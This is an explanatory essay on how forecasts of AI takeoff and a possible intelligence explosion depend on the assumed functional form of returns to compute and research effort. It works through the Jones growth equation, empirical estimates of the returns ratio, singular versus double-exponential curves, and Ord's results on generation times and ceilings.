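# How far AI takeoff forecasts depend on the assumed shape of returns to compute

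## What a takeoff model assumes about returns to compute

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from helping with research to far exceeding human ability. Forecasters mark its beginning and end differently. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures it from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group expects this to take a year and a half at full speed, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson instead modelled the time from AI that can do 20% of human cognitive work to AI that can do nearly all of it. The median was three years, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025).

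A central part of each model behind these forecasts is a *returns curve*, a function f that gives the rate of AI progress for each level of capability, compute or research input. The modeller first chooses the curve's *functional form* (the type of formula, such as a power law, a logarithm or an S-curve), then estimates its *parameters* (the numbers in the formula) from data or sets them by judgement. Data exist only for the levels that AI research has already reached. Takeoff forecasts extend the curve beyond those levels, where its values come only from the formula, so two formulas that fit past data equally well can produce very different forecasts.

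Takeoff could be fast because of a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the work of AI research, the research yields better systems, and those systems do more of the work. This is already happening to some degree. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The paper also distinguishes a loop through software from a loop through hardware. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Modellers therefore often hold the stock of chips fixed and ask how far the loop could go through better software alone.

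*Compute* here means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, with the data centres and electricity behind them. *Effective compute* is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method trains an equally good model on half the chips, effective compute doubles without any new chips. These gains have been large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 over seven years.

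### Training, experiments and inference

"Returns to compute" can refer to three relationships, and an estimate for one can be badly wrong for another. Economists describe each with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent.

Training with more compute produces a better AI model, but quality has no natural unit, and a takeoff model needs one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) measure an improvement in quality by how many extra copies of the old model would speed up research as much as the improved model does. They settle on 2 doublings of the number of copies for each doubling of training efficiency, which lies between their estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

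Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and more compute allows more experiments or larger ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, assigns an elasticity of one half to all compute used for capability research, so four times the compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. The results from a given amount of compute also depend on who chooses the experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, treats better choices as a multiplier on experiment compute.

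Inference compute, the compute that runs models after training, provides research labour, and twice the chips can run roughly twice as many copies of a model. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI's chips could support. The company can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on one benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume expert-quality AI that needs no more compute to run than today's systems.

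Doubling compute thus doubles the AI workforce but, under the one-half elasticity above, makes research only 1.41 times as fast. The standard takeoff model bases its loop on the inference relationship. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, does the same and warns that the model omits shortages of training or experiment compute. Such shortages may matter a great deal. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use data from four AI labs to estimate how far labour can substitute for scarce compute.

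### From research labour to a growth exponent

Most takeoff models of this family start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

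The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers who work in parallel speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and need coordinating. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a given research staff adds the same percentage to A every year, however large A already is. At β = 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks as A grows.

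With a constant workforce and any β above zero, percentage growth dwindles. In Jones's account of the economy, a growing population makes up for this by supplying ever more researchers. Once AI does the research, better software can play the part of the growing population. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the substitution. Let A measure how much research work an AI does per unit of compute, and let C be the compute that runs it. The total amount of AI labour is then

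L = CA

and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is just a constant. Call it k, and the whole model shrinks to

dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β.

A enters this formula in two ways. Better software makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers p, but it also supplies more researchers to look for it, which raises p. If p is below 1, percentage growth slows over time. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, percentage growth rises as A rises, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called *singular growth*.

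Much of the literature states the same condition in terms of the returns ratio r = λ/β, where λ measures the returns to research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Since p − 1 = λ − β = β(r − 1) and β is positive, p exceeds 1 exactly when r does. Davidson and Houlden explain r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than enough new AI labour to supply the next doubling, and progress accelerates.

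The papers use r for different quantities. Ord writes r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which Shah and colleagues call γ. Chan and colleagues write r for the ratio λ/β, and Davidson and Houlden do the same but adjust it for experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden's p is a version of λ. When β is close to 1, the ratio and the exponent are nearly equal, so a reader can confuse them without noticing. At λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2, and using the ratio as the exponent roughly halves the time to the singularity.

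A more serious worry is that A stands for efficiency in Ord's derivation, so the loop produces more and more AI workers of unchanged ability. Ord suggests calling the result a labour explosion. Chan and colleagues extend the model to gains in ability, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Tadepalli objects to adding up research labour on a single scale. Doing so implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which is hard to believe. The objection leaves open which way the forecast errs. Ord regards the efficiency-only model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence, while in Tadepalli's replacement fast efficiency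 gains are not enough unless AI also quickly takes over new kinds of research task.

### Where estimates of r come from

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from the record of human research. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of software, δL^λ A^(−β). This rate is constant over a period only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software. So r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, both of which can in principle be measured.

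Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r in two ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. One method uses the yearly number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and existing estimates of average efficiency growth as the output, for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

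Their other method replaces the paper counts with data on OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Compute spending grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year (in natural-logarithm units) and staff at about 0.85. Weighting compute at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives a combined input growth of 1.15. Training efficiency grew at about 1.1. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is therefore 0.96, below the threshold of 1, whereas the paper-count method gave a result above it. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that if experiment compute stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, a common way of combining the two inputs brings all their estimates below 1.

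Other estimates are similar. Tadepalli divides growth in efficiency, mainly at inference, by growth in laboratory staff and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For computer chess, which has the best records, Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, according to Shah and colleagues.

Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it by judgement. Counting gains in ability as well as efficiency doubles it to 2.8, and counting improvements made after the main training run raises it to 4. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger hardware to find new tricks for, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen with time. The final figure is close to the first only by luck, and several of the adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the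 threshold.

The inputs to these estimates are unreliable. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. Residual connections, for example, are a standard component of language models but owe much to work in computer vision. The estimates use a single average rate of software progress because no good yearly series exists. Chan and colleagues add that compute and software advanced together throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more compute. If so, the estimates of r are too high for a world in which compute stays constant. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which biases them downward. On this evidence, r could well be above or below 1.

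### A worked example with p = 1.39

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields and obtain λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. This gives a ratio of r = 1.40 / 1.01 ≈ 1.39 and an exponent of p = 1 + 1.40 − 1.01 = 1.39. They base the starting speed on evidence that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months.

An initial doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to a growth rate of ln 2 / 4.5, or 0.154 a month. Solving dA/dt = kA^p for p above 1 gives the time until A becomes infinite:

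T = 1 / ((p − 1) × initial growth rate) = 1 / (0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through this calculation in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* and note that "4.5 months" could mean either the initial pace of doubling or the time the first doubling takes. Growth accelerates from the first day, so software that starts at a 4.5-month pace doubles after 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the modeled software level reaches infinity after 19.0 months.

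Chan and colleagues take this second reading, although they stop short of infinity. Each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so what once took a year takes about five weeks. This tenfold point is less informative about AI than it may seem, because the formula puts it at the same fraction of T, the time to infinity, for any p above 1. The growth rate at time t is the initial rate divided by (1 − t/T), so it has risen tenfold when nine tenths of T has passed.

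Nobody in this literature appears to expect software to become infinite in 2028. Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down in that limit, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ord treats the date much as physicists treat a singularity in their equations, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Such a formula must eventually fail, but it can describe a long run of growth before it does, which is all a defender of the model needs.

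The value of λ deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The "stepping on toes" effect implies that λ is at most 1, and Ord and Tadepalli both restrict it this way in the model. A value of 1.40 would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 in earlier estimates unrealistic. They think the data are not enough to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio of the two is more reliable.

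If the ratio r is right, it determines whether the model explodes, but the date depends on β(r − 1), and therefore on one of the exponents that the data cannot determine. If λ is lowered to 1 and r is unchanged, β becomes 0.72, p becomes 1.28 and the time to infinity increases from 16.7 months to about 23. If λ is lowered to 1 but β stays at 1.01, p is 0.99 and there is no explosion. The calibration is useful as a worked example, which is how Li and colleagues use it, but it has little value as a forecast.

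### Uncertain numbers and an uncertain formula

The changes in the last paragraph were all to parameters. Modellers usually handle uncertainty about parameters by drawing them many times from plausible ranges and running the model on each draw. Davidson and Houlden, for instance, draw r from between 0.4 and 3.6. This is worth doing because the results can be very sensitive to the parameters. As p falls towards 1, the time to infinity grows without bound, and Li and colleagues show that if values of p right next to 1 are possible, the average waiting time is infinite even among the cases that do explode.

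But the model stays in the family dA/dt = kA^p for every choice of λ and β. Growth is slower than exponential if p is below 1, and A reaches infinity at a finite date if p is above 1. Growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of giving that value. The model therefore cannot produce growth that outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, although other formulas can.

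The power law assumes that an elasticity stays constant. With p = 1.39, a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by about 1.39%, whether software is at today's level, a hundred times that level or a billion times. Past data are relevant to at most the first case. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume constant elasticities in their version of the model, and they note that an acceleration that sustains itself at one time need not do so forever.

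On the 1.39 curve, software takes 13.9 months to become a hundred times better than at the start, and A reaches infinity 2.8 months later. If the elasticity instead drops to 1 at the hundredfold point, A keeps growing exponentially at the speed it has reached, doubling about every three weeks, and is finite at every date. The two curves are the same for the first 13.9 months, so no measurement of A in that time, however precise, could distinguish them.

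The scale used to measure capability can also obscure the form of a model. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, research productivity rises exponentially with an index of capability. If the index rises by equal steps each time A doubles, this is equivalent to a power law in A, because an exponential in the logarithm of A is a power of A.

Some modellers let r change as software improves. Davidson and Houlden make it fall by a fixed amount with every doubling of software until it reaches zero at a ceiling, and they draw the distance to the ceiling at random. Every draw uses the same rule for the fall, which they concede is very specific and might be too aggressive or too conservative. Ord makes the general point that once someone assumes a power law with an unknown exponent, the assumed form is "doing most of the work."

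A formal sensitivity analysis that varies only a model's inputs cannot measure how much the result depends on the choice of equations. Tadepalli's simulation produces a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of draws, which Tadepalli notes is not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, and that knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. All six inputs are numbers in one set of equations, which the analysis does not vary.

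## Which shapes of the returns curve lead to infinite growth in finite time

To see how much of a forecast comes from the power law itself, replace it with a curve of any shape:

dA/dt = f(A)

The level of software A still determines the speed of progress, but for now f only has to be positive at every level, so that progress never stalls. Ord calls this the positivity condition.

The time needed to reach any level follows directly. Where software improves at f(A) units a month, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) months. Adding up the small gains between a starting level A₀ and a target A₁ gives

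t(A₁) = ∫ dA / f(A), with the integral running from A₀ to A₁.

As the target goes to infinity, the integral becomes the time to infinity, t*. If t* is finite, A passes every level before that date, and growth is singular. If the integral is infinite, A still passes every level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the *blow-up condition*.

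The time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of all its successive doubling times, so a singularity requires that sum to be finite. In growth that outpaces every exponential, the doubling times shrink towards zero, but they may not shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. Doubling times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have a sum that grows without limit, while the sum of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never exceeds 1.65.

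### Faster than exponential, with no final date

In the power-law family, growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite in finite time. With an exponent of 1.39, for example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. Ord's counterexample for other curves is f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and those times add up to infinity. The solution is a double exponential, which means that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Software that starts at A = 10 reaches about 10⁷ after two units of time and 10¹⁴⁸ after five, but it remains finite at every date.

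Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce infinite growth in finite time. With f(A) = A(log A)², the nth doubling takes a time proportional to 1/n², so the doubling times have a finite sum. Software that starts at 10 reaches infinity after 0.43 units of time.

| Returns curve f(A) | Path of A over time | Length of the nth doubling, roughly in proportion to | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
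| A | e^t | 1 | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | 1/n | No |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | 1/n² | Yes |
| A^1.39 | 1/(t*−t)^2.56 | 0.76^n | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | 0.5^n | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t*−t) | e^(−2^n) | Yes |

The curves that reach infinity in finite time differ from one another more than the last column suggests. When 0.1 units of time remain before infinity, A is already about 22,000 for A(log A)², but only 10 for A² and 2.3 for e^A. The steeper the returns curve, the more of the growth happens in the final instant. Ord therefore describes A(log A)² as faster than any power-law explosion but less explosive, and e^A as slower but more explosive.

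A very small change in the curve can determine whether growth becomes infinite in finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) multiplies the logarithm by a logarithm of the logarithm, and then by a further nested logarithm. This produces triple and then quadruple exponential growth, neither of which ever reaches infinity. In each case, raising the last factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Ord finds the same sequence of curves, each of which lies between A and A^1.001 once A is large enough.

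This narrow band would not matter if growth had to follow a power law, but Ord gives a simple way to arrive at A log A instead. Let A be the number of AI researchers at work, and suppose each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another's results. Their combined output is then proportional to A log A. Ord does not put much weight on this example and concedes that duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could push growth out of the band. The stronger case for this type of growth comes from generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, which a continuous equation leaves out.

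### Two curves with the same starting returns

Suppose researchers have measured the speed of progress at today's level, which we can set to A = 1, and have also measured the elasticity there as 1.39. At least two simple curves agree with both measurements:

- the power curve, f(A) = A^1.39
- the logarithmic curve, f(A) = A(1 + 0.39 ln A)

Both curves equal 1 at A = 1 and have an elasticity of 1.39 there. The added 1 in the logarithmic curve keeps it positive at the start, where ln A is zero. A G-fold gain takes (1 − G^(−0.39))/0.39 units of time on the power curve and ln(1 + 0.39 ln G)/0.39 on the logarithmic one. One unit is about six and a half months if software initially grows at 0.154 a month, the illustrative rate used earlier.

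| Gain in A | Power curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.61 units (3.9 months) | 0.61 units (4.0 months) |
| 10 times | 1.52 units (9.9 months) | 1.64 units (10.7 months) |
| 1,000 times | 2.39 units (15.5 months) | 3.35 units (21.8 months) |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.55 units (16.6 months) | 4.75 units (30.9 months) |
| Infinite | 2.56 units (16.7 months) | Never |

The first doubling ends about a day later on the logarithmic curve than on the power curve. The speeds of progress then differ by 3%, which is too small to detect with existing measures of software progress. A year or so later, the model with the power curve is about to reach infinity, which the model with the logarithmic curve never does.

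The logarithmic curve takes 40% longer to reach a thousandfold gain than a power curve with an exponent of 1.39. A power curve with an exponent of about 1.24 would take as long as the logarithmic curve, and present data are not good enough to distinguish 1.24 from 1.39. A forecast that allows for uncertainty in the exponent therefore already covers an error of this size. But whether growth becomes infinite in finite time depends on the formula, not the fitted value, because every power curve with an exponent above 1 reaches infinity at a finite date and A(1 + c ln A) never does, for any positive c.

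This is fairly good news for takeoff forecasts, since most of them estimate how long AI takes to get from one finite milestone to another. But the ratio between the two waiting times grows with the target, from 1.4 at a thousandfold gain to nearly 1.9 at a millionfold gain, and it has no upper bound. Forecasts of how good software will be on a given date are also much more sensitive to the curve's shape. At 16.7 months, when the power curve reaches infinity, software on the logarithmic curve is 82 times better than at the start.

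### What measurements over a finite range can show

If f is continuous and positive, growth reaches any finite level in finite time. Whether it becomes infinite in finite time therefore depends only on the curve above the levels that researchers have measured, as in the earlier example where growth turns exponential after a hundredfold gain.

The returns curve can be convex without leading to infinite growth in finite time. A convex curve bends upwards, so each further unit of A adds more speed than the last. A log A, for example, is convex everywhere but has no singularity.

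The returns curve also doesn't have to be convex to produce a singularity. Suppose progress follows the power curve up to a hundredfold gain, stays at the speed it has reached until the gain is a thousandfold, and then jumps back onto the power curve. The flat stretch takes 9.7 months instead of 1.6. Someone measuring returns within it would find an elasticity of zero and might reasonably conclude that no singularity is coming. Software would still reach infinity, after 24.7 months instead of 16.7. Weak returns over a limited range only delay the singularity, as long as returns above that range are strong enough to keep the total time finite.

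An elasticity above 1 does not guarantee a singularity, even if it holds at every level. On the logarithmic curve, the elasticity falls from 1.39 at the start to 1.21 after a tenfold gain and 1.11 after a thousandfold gain. It approaches 1 but always stays above it, and there is no singularity.

Ord nevertheless counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also watching how the elasticity changes. That seems right. A constant elasticity would favour the power curve in the example and a falling one would favour the logarithmic curve, but a falling elasticity does not rule out a singularity. The curve A(1 + 0.195 ln A)² starts with the same value and elasticity as the other two, and its elasticity also falls towards 1, but it reaches infinity after about 33 months.

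Whether growth becomes infinite in finite time depends on how fast the elasticity falls toward 1. If its excess over 1 shrinks like c/ln A, growth becomes infinite in finite time only when c is above 1. For the logarithmic curve c is 1, and for the squared version it is 2. After a millionfold gain, their elasticities are 1.06 and 1.11. To tell the two curves apart, researchers would have to measure an elasticity to within a few hundredths on software a million times better than today's. The 90% intervals around current estimates of the returns ratio are more than one unit wide.

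If the true speed of progress is between half and twice the estimated speed at every level, the time to infinity changes by at most a factor of two, so a finite time stays finite. Ord makes the same point about small wobbles and added constants, which matter only if they stop progress somewhere. So for the question of whether growth becomes infinite in finite time, noise in the measured range is a smaller problem than not knowing the curve beyond that range.

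### The older dispute over the formula

Researchers were debating the shape of f long before there was data on AI writing AI code. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff built one of the first formal models, deriving its formula from a mechanism. As Sandberg (2009) describes it in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a fixed budget buys computing power, which adds to the community of computer scientists, human and artificial. The price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of that community. Each of these relationships is linear, but together they make the community grow at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so it becomes infinite in finite time. In the model, cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity from under five years to a little over 21.

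Sandberg also formalises Vernor Vinge's argument that better technology shortens the time to the next improvement. He concludes that whether this leads to a singularity or only to acceleration "depends on the exact functional form".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose name many people associate with the singularity, rejected the formulas that have one. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil works through powers above 1 and exponentials, shows that knowledge W becomes infinite under both, and prefers

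dW/dt = W + W ln W,

which gives a double exponential. Kurzweil has three reasons. Finite matter and energy make infinite knowledge hard to imagine. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling ever faster, from every three years early in the twentieth century to every year by 2005. And a network is worth something like n log n to its n users, because each user's benefit rises only with the logarithm of the network's size.

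If physical limits rule out the power curve, they also rule out the logarithmic curve, because double exponential growth eventually exceeds any finite supply of matter too, only later. In the example above, software on the logarithmic curve improves by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ in a little over six years.

The record of computing power is better evidence, but it is consistent with more than one mechanism. Kurzweil also derives a double exponential by assuming that the resources for computing grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg asks why growing knowledge would not increase those resources, and notes that any such feedback would bring back the singularity. The network argument concerns the value of a network to its users, and Kurzweil gives no evidence that research output follows the same rule. Ord's example of researchers who learn from one another is more relevant to a takeoff model, but it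 is also only a supposition.

*Modelling Continuous Progress* compares two formulas that guarantee a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed dy/dt = e^y in 2008, where y is the research time experienced by researchers who run on ever-faster computers. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, from the book *Superintelligence*, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own square. The two are the same model, because if the speed of the computers is s = e^y, then ds/dt = s × dy/dt = s².

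*Modelling Continuous Progress* then changes Bostrom's equation so that AI contributes to its own improvement gradually instead of all at once. Growth picks up sooner in the gradual versions. In one of them, AI reaches the level of general intelligence at time 1.5, compared with a little after 2 when self-improvement switches on suddenly. The explosion starts at different times in these versions, but they all have a singularity, because at high levels of intelligence the S-curve that governs AI's contribution flattens out and growth again follows the square of intelligence.

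In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked each side to write down its curve for the return on reinvested intelligence and to say which possible curves it believes history has already refuted. He sorts the positions by a number k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the process fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, the process resembles ordinary economic growth, and if it is far above 1, the process explodes.

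The arguments for these positions are more informative than the value of k because they concern the shape of the curve. The argument for a fizzle is that performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that does 1,000 units of work on itself gets a return of 6.908, reinvests it and gets 6.915, after which the third decimal place stops changing. The argument for an explosion is that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce each substantial gain in intelligence, which, if true, counts against a logarithm. A single k cannot represent this disagreement, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that the positions differ along several dimensions. Modellers have since responded to the call for explicit curves, but mostly with power laws from growth economics. Ord notes that the earlier computer scientists considered a wider range of curves.

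Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used that freedom against Bostrom. Bostrom's basic equation sets the growth of intelligence I equal to the effort that goes into improving it divided by *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises linearly with I and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall lets recalcitrance rise linearly too:

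dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I increases, the right-hand side approaches a/c. Intelligence then grows by the same amount every year, so there is no explosion. Benthall argues that recalcitrance rises because a system will make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one.

That reason is plausible, but it does not lead to this particular formula. Ideas also get harder to find in Jones's equation, which still allows infinite growth in finite time if the returns to research effort are high enough. If I and A measure the same thing, Benthall's model behaves at high levels like Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 2, a returns ratio of 0.5. Of Ho and Whitfill's three 90% intervals, only the one for reinforcement learning extends that low. Benthall does not present the model as decisive, and it is most useful for showing that one small change to Bostrom's equation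 reverses the conclusion.

### Processes that cannot reach infinity

No real process reaches infinity, and the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen used this fact to choose their growth equation. According to Sandberg, they required that knowledge neither become infinite nor start from zero at a finite date. Among power laws, only one with an exponent of exactly 1 meets both requirements, so they concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg replies that nobody has to believe an abstract model over an infinite stretch of time, and that its fit to the past and present is what counts in its favour.

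Von Foerster, who led the 1960 fit to world population, did not really believe that humanity would reach infinite numbers, Time reported. The curve matched the past well, but Sandberg notes that population has not followed it since 1970. The fit thus failed within about a decade of its publication, more than half a century before the date when the curve reaches infinity. It is reasonable to use a model only where it applies, but nothing in this formula showed where it would stop applying.

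Ord defends singular models by arguing that they can hold across a great range of capability even if they fail after a short time. On the power curve, a thousandfold gain takes 15.5 months, and growth from there to infinity takes another 1.1 months. If the ceiling on software is far above a thousandfold gain, the model can be right about nearly all the growth that matters and wrong only about the end. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, training data and intelligence itself. Some of these may be much lower than others, and growth could also stall before reaching any of them because of limitations in the AI that starts it.

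To represent a ceiling, Ord subtracts a damping term that starts small and eventually cancels all progress:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

Suppose the ceiling is a 2,000-fold gain, twice the thousandfold target. With the power curve as f, this damping removes the singularity but delays reaching the target by only six days. On this evidence, Ord's defence holds up well.

The time a thousandfold gain takes, however, also depends on how the slowdown begins, which is another choice of formula. Ord's term barely slows progress until software is close to the ceiling. If progress instead slows in proportion to the share of possible doublings already achieved, so that f(A) = A^1.39 × (1 − ln A / ln 2000), a thousandfold gain takes 25.8 months instead of 15.5, even though the ceiling and initial speed are the same. The elasticity at the start would be 1.26 instead of 1.39, a difference too small to detect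 with present data.

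## What changes when AI improves in steps

The models discussed so far are differential equations, in which any gain in A speeds up research immediately. In practice, a better training method helps with research only after someone has used it to train a model and deployed that model. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, according to *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. How soon gains feed back into research is an assumption about the model's form, separate from the choice of f, and it can determine whether the model has a singularity.

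Ord replaces the differential equation with a sequence of AI systems, each of which builds the next:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is the level of AI after n cycles of the feedback loop, and f now gives the gain per cycle instead of per month. The modeller also has to specify the *generation time* T(n), which is how long the nth cycle takes.

If every trip takes the same time, no choice of f produces a singularity, because only finitely many trips fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A² and a starting value of A = 1, the differential equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. The stepwise model goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million on the fifth trip, but it is finite at every date. With equal steps, every f that eventually outgrows every fixed multiple of A gives growth that outpaces every exponential without a singularity.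 Only a narrow band of curves did this in the continuous model.

### Ord's theorem on generation times

A singularity becomes possible again if the trips get shorter. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on have a finite sum.
- The gains from the trips add up without limit.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop completes only finitely many trips by any date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total. If both conditions hold, A passes every level before the date given by the sum of the generation times, because it passes any given level after finitely many trips, all of which end before that date.

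A singularity requires both conditions, however strongly one of them is met. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, because these times add up to infinity. In another, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, but the loop reaches a singularity after about 100 units of time.

A falling doubling time is not evidence of a coming singularity. If every generation takes the same time and multiplies A by more than the last one did, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but A never becomes infinite.

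### Solomonoff's series and a floor under it

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. Once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in number, it would halve every two. Solomonoff's equations are continuous, but Ord retells the idea in steps. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years and the researchers themselves run on the computers. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

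2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The generation times have a finite sum and speed grows without limit, so there is a singularity after four years.

The speed-up at each step can be much weaker than this. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) first assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with knowledge, because independent innovations, such as a faster algorithm and a better circuit, multiply each other's effects. He then weakened the assumption because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Speed proportional to knowledge gave only exponential growth, but speed proportional to the square of knowledge gave a singularity. Similarly, when improvement comes in steps, there is no singularity if the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, but there is one if it is n² times as fast, because all the steps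 together then take a finite time.

Now suppose that no doubling in the four-year series can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so nothing changes in the first 45 months. Computers are then 16 times as fast, and every later doubling takes three months. This removes the singularity at 48 months, when computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. A thousandfold gain takes 63 months instead of just under 48, and a millionfold gain takes 93. With a one-month minimum, a thousandfold gain takes 51.5 months.

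Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. Feedback loops in AI research take decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, months for better training methods, and seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The quickest loops cover only a small part of the work. An agent that keeps redesigning its own surrounding software might improve it for a while, but would probably soon run out of gains if the model stayed the same.

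If generation time has a floor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches a ceiling on its ability.

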